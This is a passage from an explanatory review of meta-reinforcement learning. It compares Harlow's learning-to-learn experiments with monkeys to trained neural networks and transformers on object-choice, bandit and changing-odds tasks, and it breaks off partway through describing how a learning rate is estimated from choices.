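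The comparison concerns the shape of the curves, not the speed of progress. Harlow grouped the monkeys' results by the number of problems they had completed. Wang and colleagues instead divided each network's progress from chance to top performance into stages and averaged the networks at the same stage, so a network that took 20 times as long as another could contribute to the same curve. The average leaves out the 36 networks that never reached top performance, whereas all eight of Harlow's monkeys completed the experiment.

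Each network trained on about 3.2 million problems, playing 32 copies of the game in parallel for about 100,000 episodes per copy. Harlow's monkeys had 344 problems, so each network had about 9,300 times as many.

Some of this gap arose because the monkeys had years of practice in seeing and reaching, whereas the networks started from random weights. Wang and colleagues report that the networks spent much of their early training at the lowest possible score, while they were still learning to process the images, face the screen and look at the cross. The learning curves therefore omit that early phase.

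After rising above chance, the successful networks still needed a median of 4,875 more episodes to reach top performance, and the slowest needed 82,760. Even if these figures count the episodes from all 32 copies together, the median is 14 times the monkeys' whole training. If they are counts per copy, like the overall total, the median is about 156,000 problems, or about 450 times the monkeys' training. The trained network makes choices like those of a trained monkey, but it is a poor model of how quickly a monkey acquires a learning set.

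### Variants of the task

A network can solve the standard task by remembering only the first photograph it chose and whether that choice was rewarded. If it was, the network chooses the same photograph again, and if not, it chooses whatever appears beside it. Several variants of the task affect this shortcut.

In a harder version that Wang and colleagues mention in the 2016 paper, only one photograph returns on every trial of an episode, each time with a new one beside it. The program randomly makes the recurring photograph the one to choose or the one to avoid. If the network chooses the other photograph on trial 1, that photograph never returns. To choose reliably on trial 2, the network must then recognise the photograph it did not choose and infer its value from the outcome of trial 1. A network that remembered only its own choice would be right on 75% of second trials. Wang and colleagues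 report that their system solved this version.

Lockhart, Parks and Davenport gave monkeys a similar problem in 1963, and the monkeys' performance fell to chance when the object they had chosen disappeared. But those monkeys had learned on ordinary pairs, while the network trained on the harder version.

The 2018 study includes a control to check that the network assigned photographs to roles and did not rely on a simpler strategy. In this control, the rewarded photograph stays the same and the unrewarded one is new on every trial. The network performed as well as before, with chance accuracy on trial 1 and near-perfect accuracy afterwards.

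However, a network can learn an even simpler strategy in this control. The rewarded photograph is the only familiar one from trial 2 on, so the network can choose whatever it has seen before and ignore the rewards. The researchers trained the network on this variant, so it could have learned that strategy. A more informative test would train a network on the standard task, freeze its weights, and then start replacing the unrewarded photograph. A network that remembered only its first choice would then fall to chance on trial 2 whenever that choice had been wrong.

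Miconi describes a version in which the two objects of a problem appear one at a time, in random order. The agent selects or ignores each object, and receives a reward of 1 for selecting the rewarded object or ignoring the unrewarded one. Miconi's format represents the presentation of each object as one state, with the two stimuli as variables and the reward rules fixed. Miconi attributes this version to the 2016 paper, but the harder task in that paper shows two photographs on every trial.

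Because the agent is also rewarded for correctly ignoring an object, it can learn from either action whether that object is the rewarded one. An agent that has learned that exactly one object is rewarded can then respond correctly the first time the second object appears, while one that learns about each object separately has to guess. Over ten presentations, the first agent would average 9.5 correct responses and the second about 9.0, a difference of only about half a response, so experimenters should score the second object's first appearance on its own.

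In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022) replaced the photographs with numbers. Their agent moves left or right along a line of 17 positions and can perceive eight of them. Between trials it returns to a central position for a reward of 0.2, as with the cross in the photograph version. It then chooses between two numbers placed on the line, one of which brings a reward of 1 and the other −1. An episode has five trials and the first choice is a guess, so the expected reward from the choices is at most 4.

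A single layer of 20 units solved this version perfectly, taking about 35 steps for all five trials. This suggests that the rule is easy to learn, and that the vision, the steering and the long delays made the original simulation difficult. The evidence is indirect, though, because the two networks also work differently. The network of Chalvidal and colleagues learns quickly within an episode by changing the weights of its layer at every step, following an update rule learned in training. To apply the frozen-weight test to such a network, experimenters have to freeze the update rule and let the weights change.

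The numbers are integers from 0 to 10, which make 55 pairs and, since either number can be the correct one, 110 problems. Training can cover every problem many times, but the network cannot store the answers, since each number is as likely to be right as wrong. However, the test problems come from the same 110, so a perfect score does not show that the skill would carry over to new stimuli. Riopelle tested this by training monkeys on every combination of four objects and then giving them problems with objects they had never seen. The held-out photographs of 2016 served the same purpose.

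### What the translation left out

The networks lose their short-term memory after every pair, so they cannot confuse one problem with the next or recall the outcome of an earlier problem when an old photograph returns. Remembering a photograph's earlier role would not have helped in training, because each of the 1,000 photographs returned thousands of times and its role was random each time. Monkeys can remember individual pairs for months, and theories of what they learn differ mainly in how they explain this, so the simulation cannot help to decide between those theories.

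The task given to neural networks also has no counterpart to a monkey's liking for a particular object, because the photographs have no value to an untrained network apart from the rewards attached to them. A network may still come to favour some photographs by chance, for example because its image-processing layers respond to them more strongly, but neither study reports checking for this.

Neither study tests for Harlow's error factors. The program could record every choice, its outcome and the positions of the photographs, so researchers could calculate how often a half-trained network returned to the same side or switched away from the correct photograph after a reward. They could also compare correct choices after rewarded and unrewarded first trials at each stage of training. Monkeys do better after a rewarded first trial early in training, but after an unrewarded one later. The same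 shift in the networks would be more convincing evidence of a resemblance than similar curves, which very different learners can produce.

### Networks and monkeys that learn across problems

The 2016 and 2018 networks learn each test problem with fixed weights. In *Schema formation in a neural population subspace underlies learning-to-learn*, Goudar, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2023) asked whether learning could speed up in a network whose weights never stop changing. On each trial, their network received one of two stimuli, waited a second and gave one of two responses. It had to learn which response went with which stimulus. This task is close to Miconi's version with single objects, except that the training algorithm used the network's errors rather than a reward. The algorithm adjusted the weights after each trial, and once the network responded accurately enough, it moved on to two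 new stimuli.

The networks took a few thousand trials to learn the first problem and a few hundred to learn the second. Over the next few hundred problems, the number fell to about 20, compared with 15 to 20 for experienced macaques on similar problems. All thirty networks, each with different starting weights, showed the effect, whereas most networks failed in the visual version of Harlow's task. Goudar and colleagues caution that a network that starts with no prior knowledge is hard to compare with an animal, so they left the first problem out of their measure of progress.

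Goudar's network would fail the frozen-weight test, because it could not learn new pairs with fixed weights. But its learning speeds up with experience, which is what Harlow meant by learning to learn. Each change to its weights makes later changes more effective, whereas training gives the 2016 network a second learning procedure that runs in its activity. Even after 1,000 problems, Goudar's network still needed about 20 trials to learn a pair that a perfect learner could solve after one.

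Goudar and colleagues traced the speed-up to patterns of activity that recurred from problem to problem. On average, between two and three dimensions of the network's activity accounted for 88.5% of its variation, and these represented the timing of the trial and the choice between the responses. Patterns specific to individual stimuli accounted for much less. To test whether reusing the decision patterns caused the faster learning, the researchers changed the output connections after the first problem so that the old patterns could no longer produce the responses. The network then learned the second problem as slowly as a new network learns its first. Control changes that left the decision patterns in use did not have this effect.

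In *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same reuse in living animals. They recorded from the dorsolateral premotor cortex, a region involved in planning movements, while three macaques learned which of two buttons to press for each new picture. After the first pair of pictures, the monkeys learned one or two more pairs and then returned to the first. For two of the monkeys, the experimenters then reversed the correct buttons for that pair.

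A decoder, a program trained to read the monkey's decision from the activity during the first pair, also worked on the later pairs. A decoder for the pictures failed even when the first pair returned. The activity patterns for decisions thus stayed much the same, unlike those for pictures. In both monkeys that faced the reversal, the more closely a later task reused the decision patterns of the first, the fewer trials it took. The correlation accounted for about half of the variation, but it rests on three sessions per monkey and does not prove that reuse caused the faster learning. Goudar and colleagues could test that causal link directly only in their network.

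The monkeys may have learned later pairs faster partly because they had warmed up, since the first pair always came first in a session. The reversal took longer to learn than the first pair, and the decision patterns did not carry over to it, although the movements were the same. Harlow's monkeys had done better on reversals than on original problems, but they had already worked through hundreds of problems and practiced reversals regularly.

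Learning to learn can include learning how a trial works, as well as which option is correct. In *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, mice had to poke one port to start a trial and another to choose. The ports were arranged differently in each problem, but the mice made fewer pokes out of order from one problem to the next. In the simulated Harlow task, the cross always looks the same, so the network can store that part of the routine in its weights.

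### What a pass shows

A network that passes with frozen weights and held-out photographs has learned in one trial whether to choose or avoid a picture that is new to it. Wang and colleagues describe this as binding an unfamiliar image to a specific role in the task. In the recurring-image version, passing also shows that the network can use the outcome for one picture to judge another.

In millions of training problems, one picture was always right and the other wrong, and the right one never changed within an episode. The network therefore only has to discover which picture is right. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from examples without changes to their weights, distinguishes choosing a familiar task, combining known relations and inferring an unfamiliar rule, and proposes testing them separately with the same objects and movements. In one test, an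 example shows the robot which of two known bins to use. In another, the robot must infer an unfamiliar rule that matches an object's size to a slot. Harlow's task is closer to the first test, with the important difference that its objects are new.

Passing several tasks does not by itself show a more general ability. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* reports six simulations, which trained networks separately for each task, and the Harlow network was larger than most of the others. The simulations support the claim that one training method can produce different specialised learners, but they do not show that a network trained on Harlow's task could learn a bandit task. A 2018 summary for general readers by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, published under the same title, goes further and says that the network had "learned general principles about how to learn efficiently".

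With a transformer, Harlow's task would test memory less and the use of what is remembered more. A recurrent network must learn to carry the first outcome through dozens of steps, whereas a transformer can look it up in its record of earlier inputs. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined a related ability in a transformer trained on planning tasks modelled on experiments with rodents. The transformer learned to represent environments in matching ways even when their sensory stimuli differed, much as a solver of Harlow's task must treat each new pair of objects as an instance of the same problem. But the study did not use Harlow's task, and navigation requires the agent to learn much more than which of two objects is right.

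Testing whether an agent can discover a new rule would require a different design. Experimenters could train a network on the standard task and then test it on win-shift problems, in which the food moves to the other object after a rewarded choice. A network that had learned only Harlow's rule would repeat the rewarded choice and be wrong. If the program cleared the network's activity after every pair of objects, the network could never detect the new rule, because each pair would look like the start of an ordinary problem. The experimenters would have to keep its activity across a series of pairs that followed the new rule and measure whether its second-trial choices improved from one pair to the next.

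## Bandit tasks with fixed reward odds

In Harlow's task, a single outcome shows which object is correct. A single outcome in a bandit task is much less informative, because a good lever sometimes gives no reward and a poor one sometimes gives a reward. The player has to decide how much evidence to collect and how much reward to give up for it. Bandit tasks are therefore the simplest test of whether an agent has learned to explore.

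### Exploration, exploitation and regret

A player exploits by choosing the option that looks best so far, and explores by choosing another option to learn more about it. Exploring usually brings less reward now but may bring more later.

Suppose a player knows that one lever pays on 55% of pulls and knows nothing about the other, so its expected chance of paying is 50%. With one pull left, the known lever is the better choice. With two pulls left, choosing the known lever both times wins an average of 2 × 0.55 = 1.10 times. A player who tries the unknown lever first wins half the time, and after a win, the lever's expected chance of paying again is 2/3. After a loss, the player returns to the known lever. This strategy wins an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108 times, so exploring is slightly better.

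Exploring is worth more when more pulls remain. With one pull left, the known lever would have to give a reward 50% of the time to be as good as trying the unknown lever. This threshold rises to 55.6% with two pulls left and 59.1% with three.

Researchers usually score bandit players by their regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best lever. Over T trials it is

R = Σ (μ* − μₐₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T,

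where μ* is the expected reward of the best lever and μₐₜ is the expected reward of the lever chosen on trial t. If the levers pay 31% and 78% of the time, each pull of the worse one adds 0.47 to the regret, even if that pull happens to win. The experimenter can calculate regret because the program knows the odds, which the agent does not.

When both odds are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the better lever pays on 2/3 of pulls on average. A player who guesses wins half the time, so guessing has a regret of about 16.7 over 100 trials. Win-stay, lose-shift, which is perfect in Harlow's task, has a regret of about 7.7. It switches away from the better lever after every loss, so its regret keeps growing throughout the episode.

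### Gittins indices, UCB and Thompson sampling

Researchers compare trained networks with hand-designed bandit algorithms. One is the greedy algorithm, which always chooses the lever with the best average reward so far. If lever A has given a reward on 12 of 20 pulls and lever B on 2 of 5, the greedy algorithm chooses A.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each lever's average, with larger bonuses for levers with fewer pulls, and choose the lever with the highest total. In the version that Duan and colleagues used, a lever's score on trial t is its average plus c√(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of times the player has pulled it and c is an adjustable constant. With c = 1, on trial 26 lever A scores 0.60 + 0.57 = 1.17 and lever B scores 0.40 + 1.14 = 1.54, so the algorithm chooses B.

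Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, chooses each lever with the probability that it is the best. *TS-Insight* (2025) explains that the algorithm makes one random guess of each lever's odds and pulls the lever with the highest guess. The guesses come from the range of odds that fit the evidence, which is wide for a lever with few pulls, so that lever's guess is sometimes the highest. With the record above, and all odds equally likely at the start, Thompson sampling chooses B about 22% of the time.

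The Gittins index, which John Gittins introduced in 1979, builds on the break-even calculation above. A lever's index is the certain payment per pull that would be as good as playing the lever with the freedom to stop at any time. The player calculates each lever's index separately and pulls the lever with the highest one.

This rule is Bayes-optimal under certain conditions, meaning that no strategy earns a higher average reward across the family of problems. Gittins proved this for an endless series of trials in which later rewards count for less, and Duan and colleagues describe the rule that way. Wang and colleagues instead describe it as optimal for a fixed number of trials, but on a 100-trial episode it performs very well without being strictly optimal. The levers must also be independent, so that pulling one reveals nothing about the others.

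### Independent levers

Wang and colleagues compared these algorithms with the network from their 2016 bandit experiment, in which the two levers had independent odds. The network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but higher regret than Gittins.

Duan and colleagues point out that researchers mostly designed algorithms such as UCB and Thompson sampling for low regret over very long runs, which leaves room to beat them in short ones. This makes the network's better results less impressive. The network also trained on episodes of exactly 100 trials and received the trial number as an input, so it could learn to explore less towards the end.

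Duan and colleagues tested networks on bandits with more levers, again with uniformly drawn odds. They gave Thompson sampling and Gittins the distribution of the odds, and they tuned each algorithm's settings for every condition. The table shows the average total reward over 1,000 problems in five of their nine conditions.

| Levers | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson | UCB | Gittins | Network |
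|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With only 10 pulls, the greedy player does as well as Gittins, so a good score there isn't evidence that an agent explores. Thompson sampling does badly with 50 levers and 100 pulls. With so many untried levers, at least one nearly always gets a higher guess than a lever that has already proved good, so the algorithm keeps trying new ones.

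The network matches Gittins over 100 pulls but falls behind over 500. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it collects 95% as much reward as Gittins but has about twice the regret. A player who knew the best lever from the start would average about 490, which is about 51 more than the network and about 26 more than Gittins.

To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins player's choices, and it did as well as the Gittins player. The network could therefore play that well, and the shortfall came from training by reward.

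### Levers with linked odds

Unlike a general-purpose algorithm, a network trained on a family of problems can exploit regularities in that family. To test this, Wang and colleagues linked the reward probabilities of the two levers so that p₂ = 1 − p₁. If one lever gives a reward 75% of the time, the other gives one 25% of the time.

A win on one lever then gives the same information as a loss on the other, so the player learns the same amount whichever lever it pulls and never needs to explore. The best strategy is to keep a tally and pull the lever with more points. Each win on lever 1 or loss on lever 2 counts as a point for lever 1, and the opposite outcomes count for lever 2.

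Wang and colleagues used four such families. In the uniform family, p₁ could take any value between 0 and 1. It was either 0.1 or 0.9 in the easy family, 0.25 or 0.75 in the medium family, and 0.4 or 0.6 in the hard family. The table shows the expected regret of three simple players over 100 trials, calculated from the odds.

| Set | Odds | Guessing | Win-stay, lose-shift | Keeping a tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
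| Easy | 0.9 and 0.1 | 40 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 0.75 and 0.25 | 25 | 12.6 | 1.0 |
| Hard | 0.6 and 0.4 | 10 | 8.0 | 2.3 |

To be at least 90% sure which lever is better, a player needs a lead of one point in the easy set, two in the medium set and six in the hard set. Win-stay, lose-shift uses only the last outcome. That is nearly enough in the easy set, but in the hard set the strategy does little better than guessing.

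Wang and colleagues trained networks on each of the five families, four with linked levers and one with independent levers, and tested each network on all five. Networks trained on any linked family did better on the linked problems than networks trained on independent levers. They did about as well as Gittins on the linked problems, but this does not show that they had found the best strategy, since Gittins treats the levers as independent.

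Training on linked levers hurt performance on independent ones. Suppose that lever 1 gives a reward 90% of the time and lever 2 gives one 70% of the time. A player that keeps a tally suited to linked levers counts every win on lever 2 as evidence against lever 1. If it starts with lever 2, it may stay there and lose an average of 0.2 rewards per pull, while its tally increasingly favors the worse lever.

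Skills carried over between the linked families. Networks trained on the easy or medium set also did well on the uniform family, and they did as well on the hard set as networks trained on it, or slightly better. This is possible because keeping a tally of the whole episode is the best strategy in all four linked families, so a network that has learned to do this needs no new strategy when the odds become less favourable.

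Networks trained on the hard set did relatively poorly on the other linked sets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hard problems may have been difficult to learn. The odds support this explanation, because in the hard set a perfect player earns at most 10 more points per episode than one who guesses, compared with 40 in the easy set, so the reward signal for improving is much weaker.

### Paying for information

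A player with linked levers can learn everything it needs while always pulling the lever that looks best. Wang and colleagues designed another task in which the player has to give up reward to get information.

The task has eleven levers and five trials per episode. Each lever pays the same amount throughout an episode. One of the first ten is the target and pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh lever pays a tenth of the target's number, so a payment of 0.3 means lever 3 is the target. The target changes from episode to episode, but the rule for the eleventh lever stays the same.

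On the first trial, the informative lever pays 0.55 on average, while each of the other ten pays an average of (5 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.4. But a player who pulls the informative lever once and then the target four times earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average.

A player who instead searches the ten levers one by one has a 1/10 chance of first finding the target on any given one of the five trials. The total is then 25, 21, 17, 13 or 9, depending on when the search succeeds. The search fails half the time, and the player then earns 5. The average is (25 + 21 + 17 + 13 + 9)/10 + 0.5 × 5 = 11.

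The trained network pulled the informative lever on the first trial and the target lever on the other four. Thompson sampling searched for the target one lever at a time, even though it was given the structure of the task. It pulls only the lever that is best in the version of the task it has sampled, and the informative lever is never the best. UCB did worse still because it tries every lever once, so it moved on even after finding the target.

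However, Wang and colleagues made the task easier for the network by giving it the last reward in one-hot form, as a row of inputs with only one switched on. Each possible reward from the informative lever had its own input, so the network did not have to tell 0.3 from 0.4.

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), Kuo, Dabney and colleagues repeated the task with six trials and with the reward given as a plain number. Their standard recurrent network learned to pull the informative lever first but did not consistently use the information it gained. A second network succeeded. Its recurrent part was trained only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate part learned to choose actions from the resulting summary. The standard network was also a different kind of recurrent network from the one used in 2016,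 so the reward format may not be the only reason it failed.

This result shows that an experimenter should score the first and second pulls separately. Pulling the informative lever first can be a habit stored in the weights, because that lever is the same in every episode. Only the second pull shows whether the agent learned anything within the episode.

### Why training favours Bayes-optimal play

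Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explained in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* why networks trained on a family of problems should approach Bayes-optimal play. In the earlier example, lever 0 had paid on three of four pulls, and the formula gave it a 4/6 chance of paying on the next. Among all the training episodes with that record, lever 0 does pay on the next pull 4/6 of the time.

Training adjusts the network towards the choices that worked best on average after histories of this kind, so the network never has to calculate this probability by the formula. Ortega and colleagues describe this as turning a hard inference problem into one of fitting a function to examples.

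The argument holds only if the network is large enough to represent the best strategy, training finds that strategy, and the test problem belongs to the training family. Duan's network fell short with 50 levers and 500 pulls, which shows that training can fail to find the best strategy.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the prediction on 14 tasks whose best strategy they could calculate, including four two-armed bandits. Their bandit networks had 256 long short-term memory units, compared with 48 in the 2016 experiment, and the episodes were shorter, at 20 trials. Across ten training runs, the networks earned almost the same rewards as the Bayes-optimal player. In the paper's examples, networks trained on 20-trial episodes also continued to play well up to trial 30.

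Mikulik and colleagues then asked whether the networks also worked like Bayes-optimal players internally. With two levers that each give either a reward or nothing, a Bayes-optimal player only has to remember four numbers, the wins and losses on each lever. They trained a small additional network to translate one player's state into the other's, and checked whether the translated state led to equally good choices.

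The translation worked well from the trained network to the Bayes-optimal player but less well in the opposite direction. The trained network's activity contained the four counts, but apparently also other details, such as the order of the outcomes. Win-loss-win and loss-win-win produce the same counts but may leave a recurrent network in different states, and training does not reward the network for discarding such details.

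Mikulik and colleagues could often recover the counts from the activity of untrained networks too, so finding them in a trained network does not show that training put them there. They suspect that a large random network responds differently to almost every history and so keeps a record of it by accident. The additional check on the choices is more informative, since an untrained network does not choose well.

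### Does the activity hold a belief?

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that the activity of these networks after training is a belief state, meaning a probability for each problem the agent might be facing, and that the output layer chooses the best action for that belief.

Alver and Precup compared two recurrent networks on a bandit with only two possible problems, in which one lever always gives a reward and the other never does. An episode has ten pulls. One network was ordinary. They cleared the other's memory after every pull, but from the second pull onwards it received the identity of the current problem as an input. Both networks guessed on the first pull and then always chose correctly, for an average reward of 9.5 per episode. They concluded that the ordinary network's memory also carries a belief about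 which problem it faces.

This experiment supports the account only weakly. The task is Harlow's with levers in place of objects, and every successful player averages 9.5, with 0.5 from the first pull and 9 from the rest. A win-stay, lose-shift rule would reach the same score without representing any probabilities. After one pull the player can know which lever gives the reward, so the task cannot show whether the activity tracks degrees of belief. The results of Mikulik and colleagues are better evidence because their bandits leave the player uncertain throughout the episode.

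The account resembles the hypothesis mentioned earlier that such networks identify which training problem they face, and it helps explain why they fail on unfamiliar problems. Alver and Precup discuss a simulated ant-like robot whose network, trained only on walking forwards, could not learn to walk backwards at test time. They also expect poor results when rewards are rare, because the network then gets little evidence about which problem it faces.

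Kuo and colleagues applied the translation method of Mikulik and colleagues to a two-armed bandit with 40 pulls. Both their standard network and the one trained to predict came close to the best possible reward, but the predicting network's summary layer was considerably closer to the four counts than the standard network's corresponding layer. Two networks with almost the same regret can thus store the evidence differently.

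How a network stores evidence can affect how quickly it learns when the task changes. Kuo and colleagues trained both networks on the informative-lever task with targets only among levers 1 to 5, then moved the targets to levers 6 to 10. The predicting network learned the new version much faster. But the standard network had not fully mastered the original task, so the comparison does not isolate this effect.

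### Transformers and Thompson sampling

Researchers later asked the same questions about transformers. In one common method, the decision-pretrained transformer, the model trains on many records of past pulls, each labelled with the best lever in that problem, and learns to predict that lever from the record. The model then plays a new bandit with its weights fixed, choosing each lever with the predicted probability that it is the best one.

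Earlier theoretical work had shown that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this amounts to Thompson sampling. The reasoning resembles that of Ortega and colleagues. Among all training problems with the same record, each lever is the best in a certain share of cases. A model that predicts these shares accurately chooses each lever with the probability that it is the best, as Thompson sampling does.

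In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers trained in practice behave like Thompson samplers. They derived two conditions that any Thompson-like player must meet.

- **The order must not matter.** If the odds are fixed, only the number of pulls and the total reward of each lever are relevant. A player that sees the same pulls in a different order must choose with the same probabilities.
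- **The player must not expect to change its mind in a particular direction.** Suppose that it now chooses lever A with probability 0.7. It may choose A more or less often after further pulls, but averaged over all the futures that it predicts itself, the probability must still be 0.7.

For the first test, Chen and colleagues took 5,000 bandit problems, each with a record of pulls, and sorted each record from the lowest reward to the highest. For bandits with continuous rewards, they also ran a version that replaced the individual rewards but kept the totals. The standard model failed every test. The second condition requires a model that predicts rewards as well as actions, so they built two such variants. One failed every test of this condition, and the other failed all but two.

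Some of these models still played well. On bandits whose rewards follow a bell curve, one variant's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, although its choice probabilities differed. Chen and colleagues also built a model that ignores order by design, which guaranteed that it would pass the sorting test. It still failed the other tests, so sensitivity to order was not the main problem.

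With 5,000 samples, even a small consistent difference is statistically significant, so the tests show that the deviations are systematic but not that they are large. A model that fails them may still play well. A Gittins player would pass the sorting test but generally fail the second test, because it always chooses the lever with the highest index, even though it can expect to switch to another lever after further pulls. A model that fails only the second test might therefore be better than Thompson sampling. A model that fails the sorting test uses information that no ideal player needs.

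Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, propose a method for finding which known algorithm a trained model most resembles. They search for histories on which the candidate algorithms disagree, fix this set before looking at the model, and then compare the model's choice probabilities with those of each candidate. The distance between two sets of choice probabilities on a given history is half the sum of their absolute differences, so 0 means identical and 1 means completely different.

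The record at the beginning of this section has 12 wins in 20 pulls on lever A and 2 in 5 on lever B. Given this record, the greedy player chooses B with probability 0, Thompson sampling with probability 0.22 and UCB with probability 1. UCB is easy to tell from the other two, but greedy play and Thompson sampling are only 0.22 apart. Wu and colleagues show that matching a model to the closest candidate is safe if the candidates are more than twice as far from each other as the model is from that candidate. Here, a model would have to be within 0.11 of Thompson sampling to rule out greedy play.

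Wu and colleagues first trained a transformer to copy UCB on bandits, and it closely reproduced the algorithm's choices. They then trained models by reward on a different task, in which the agent gives up reward for noisy clues before guessing a hidden answer. Models rewarded only for the final result came closest to the optimal planner, while those rewarded for the immediate progress of each step came closest to a player that looks only one step ahead. What a model learns therefore depends on the reward as well as the task. The method compares models only with algorithms the experimenters chose, so a model may be following a rule that is not among them.

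### What a low regret score hides

Regret scores are usually averages over many test problems, and very different players can have the same average. Suppose the better lever of a bandit gives a reward 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. A player that makes ten wrong pulls in every episode of 100 trials has a regret of 10 × 0.5 = 5. Another player settles on one lever after a few pulls, choosing the better lever in 90% of episodes and the worse one in the rest. Its average regret is also about 0.1 × 100 × 0.5 = 5. The second player has stopped learning, which longer episodes would reveal because its average regret would keep growing. Wang and colleagues plotted one agent's wrong pulls on every trial of 300 test episodes, which makes such patterns visible.

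The same regret also means different things in different families of tasks. Over 100 trials, a regret of 8 is one fifth of the regret from random guessing in the easy set of linked levers, but four fifths of it in the hard set. Experimenters can make scores comparable by reporting where each score falls between the regret of random guessing and the regret of the best strategy they can calculate.

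A Bayes-optimal agent is the best on average over the problems in training, so even a perfect score applies only to that family of problems. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain those situations were, whereas people tend to avoid options whose odds they do not know. The study proposes changes to the training procedure that make agents sensitive to their own lack of knowledge. Without such changes, training on linked levers gives a network no incentive to act more cautiously with independent ones, because no training problem rewarded caution about the link.

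## Bandit and reversal tasks with changing reward odds

If a lever's odds never change, a player should count all its outcomes equally, because the first is as informative as the latest. If the odds can change during an episode, old outcomes become misleading. A player who keeps counting them equally will stay too long with a lever that has stopped giving rewards, while one who counts only the last few outcomes will leave a good lever after a little bad luck. The right balance depends on how often the odds change, which is called volatility. A task with changing odds can therefore show whether an agent adjusts how it learns, as well as whether it learns.

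### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

A simple learner for such tasks keeps a value V for each lever, its estimate of the reward to expect, and corrects this value after every pull:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward received and r − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error the learner corrects on each trial. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the rule in 1972 to describe conditioning in animals.

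Suppose a lever has been giving a reward on 80% of pulls and V has reached 0.80. The odds then drop to 20%, and only one of the next five pulls is rewarded.

| Pull after the change | Reward | V with α = 0.1 | V with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

One loss takes the fast learner's value below 0.5, while the slow learner's value is still above 0.5 after five pulls. But if the odds had stayed at 80% and the first loss had been bad luck, it would still have cut the fast learner's value to 0.40. While a lever gives a reward on 80% of pulls, the fast learner's value typically differs from 0.80 by about 0.23 and the slow learner's by about 0.09. At a learning rate of 1, the value equals the last outcome, and the learner in effect follows win-stay, lose-shift.

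### How people respond to volatility

*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people change their learning rate to suit the volatility of the reward odds. Eighteen volunteers chose between a blue and a green rectangle on each trial, and choosing the correct colour earned the number of points shown on it. The points on blue varied at random between 0 and 100, and green offered 100 minus that number. People therefore sometimes chose the less likely colour because it offered more points, and these choices helped to reveal how likely they thought each colour was to be correct.

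In the stable block, blue was correct on 75% of 120 trials. In the volatile block of 170 trials, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the volunteers did the stable block first. Behrens and colleagues fitted the Rescorla-Wagner rule to the choices from the later part of each block, and the fitted learning rates were higher in the volatile block, whichever block came first.

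Behrens and colleagues also built a Bayesian learner that estimates the current odds, the volatility, and how likely the volatility is to change. It has no preset learning rate. A run of surprising outcomes raises its estimate of the volatility, and it then gives more weight to each new outcome. The average human learning rates were within one standard error of this learner's. In their supplement, they report that it predicted 87% of the volunteers' choices, compared with 85% for a model with one fitted rate per person and 86% for a model with a separate rate for each block. The margin is small, but the other models had 18 or 36 learning rates fitted to the data, while the Bayesian learner had none.

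A second group of 18 people did a shorter version of the task in a brain scanner. When they saw an outcome, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the estimated volatility. With only 120 trials, however, the difference in learning rate between the blocks was no more than a trend.

*Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* also reports higher learning rates with greater volatility in a later group. The average fitted rates were 0.39 without volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. A rate of 0.39 is high for odds that never change, since an ideal learner would give each new outcome less and less weight. The study therefore supports the claim that people adjust their learning rates in the right direction, but not that those rates are ideal.

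### Networks that had to infer the volatility

In 2016, Wang and colleagues gave a network two levers with reward probabilities p and 1 − p. The value of p jumped rarely in some episodes and often in others. The network had no input indicating which kind of episode it was in, so it had to infer from its rewards how often p jumped.

With its weights frozen, the network had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a learning rate of 0.5. The first two were weak baselines, because UCB treats the odds as fixed and this version of Thompson sampling assumed the same volatility in every episode. The Rescorla-Wagner learner was a stronger baseline, since 0.5 was the best single rate for this mix of episodes. The network must therefore have done something better than apply one fixed rate, but it did not necessarily adjust a learning rate.

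To look for such an adjustment, Wang and colleagues estimated a learning rate from the network's choices. The method works as follows.

1. Pick a candidate learning rate α and a number β that sets how strictly choices follow values.
2. Apply the Rescorla-Wagner rule to the outcomes the agent actually received, which gives a value for each lever before every choice.
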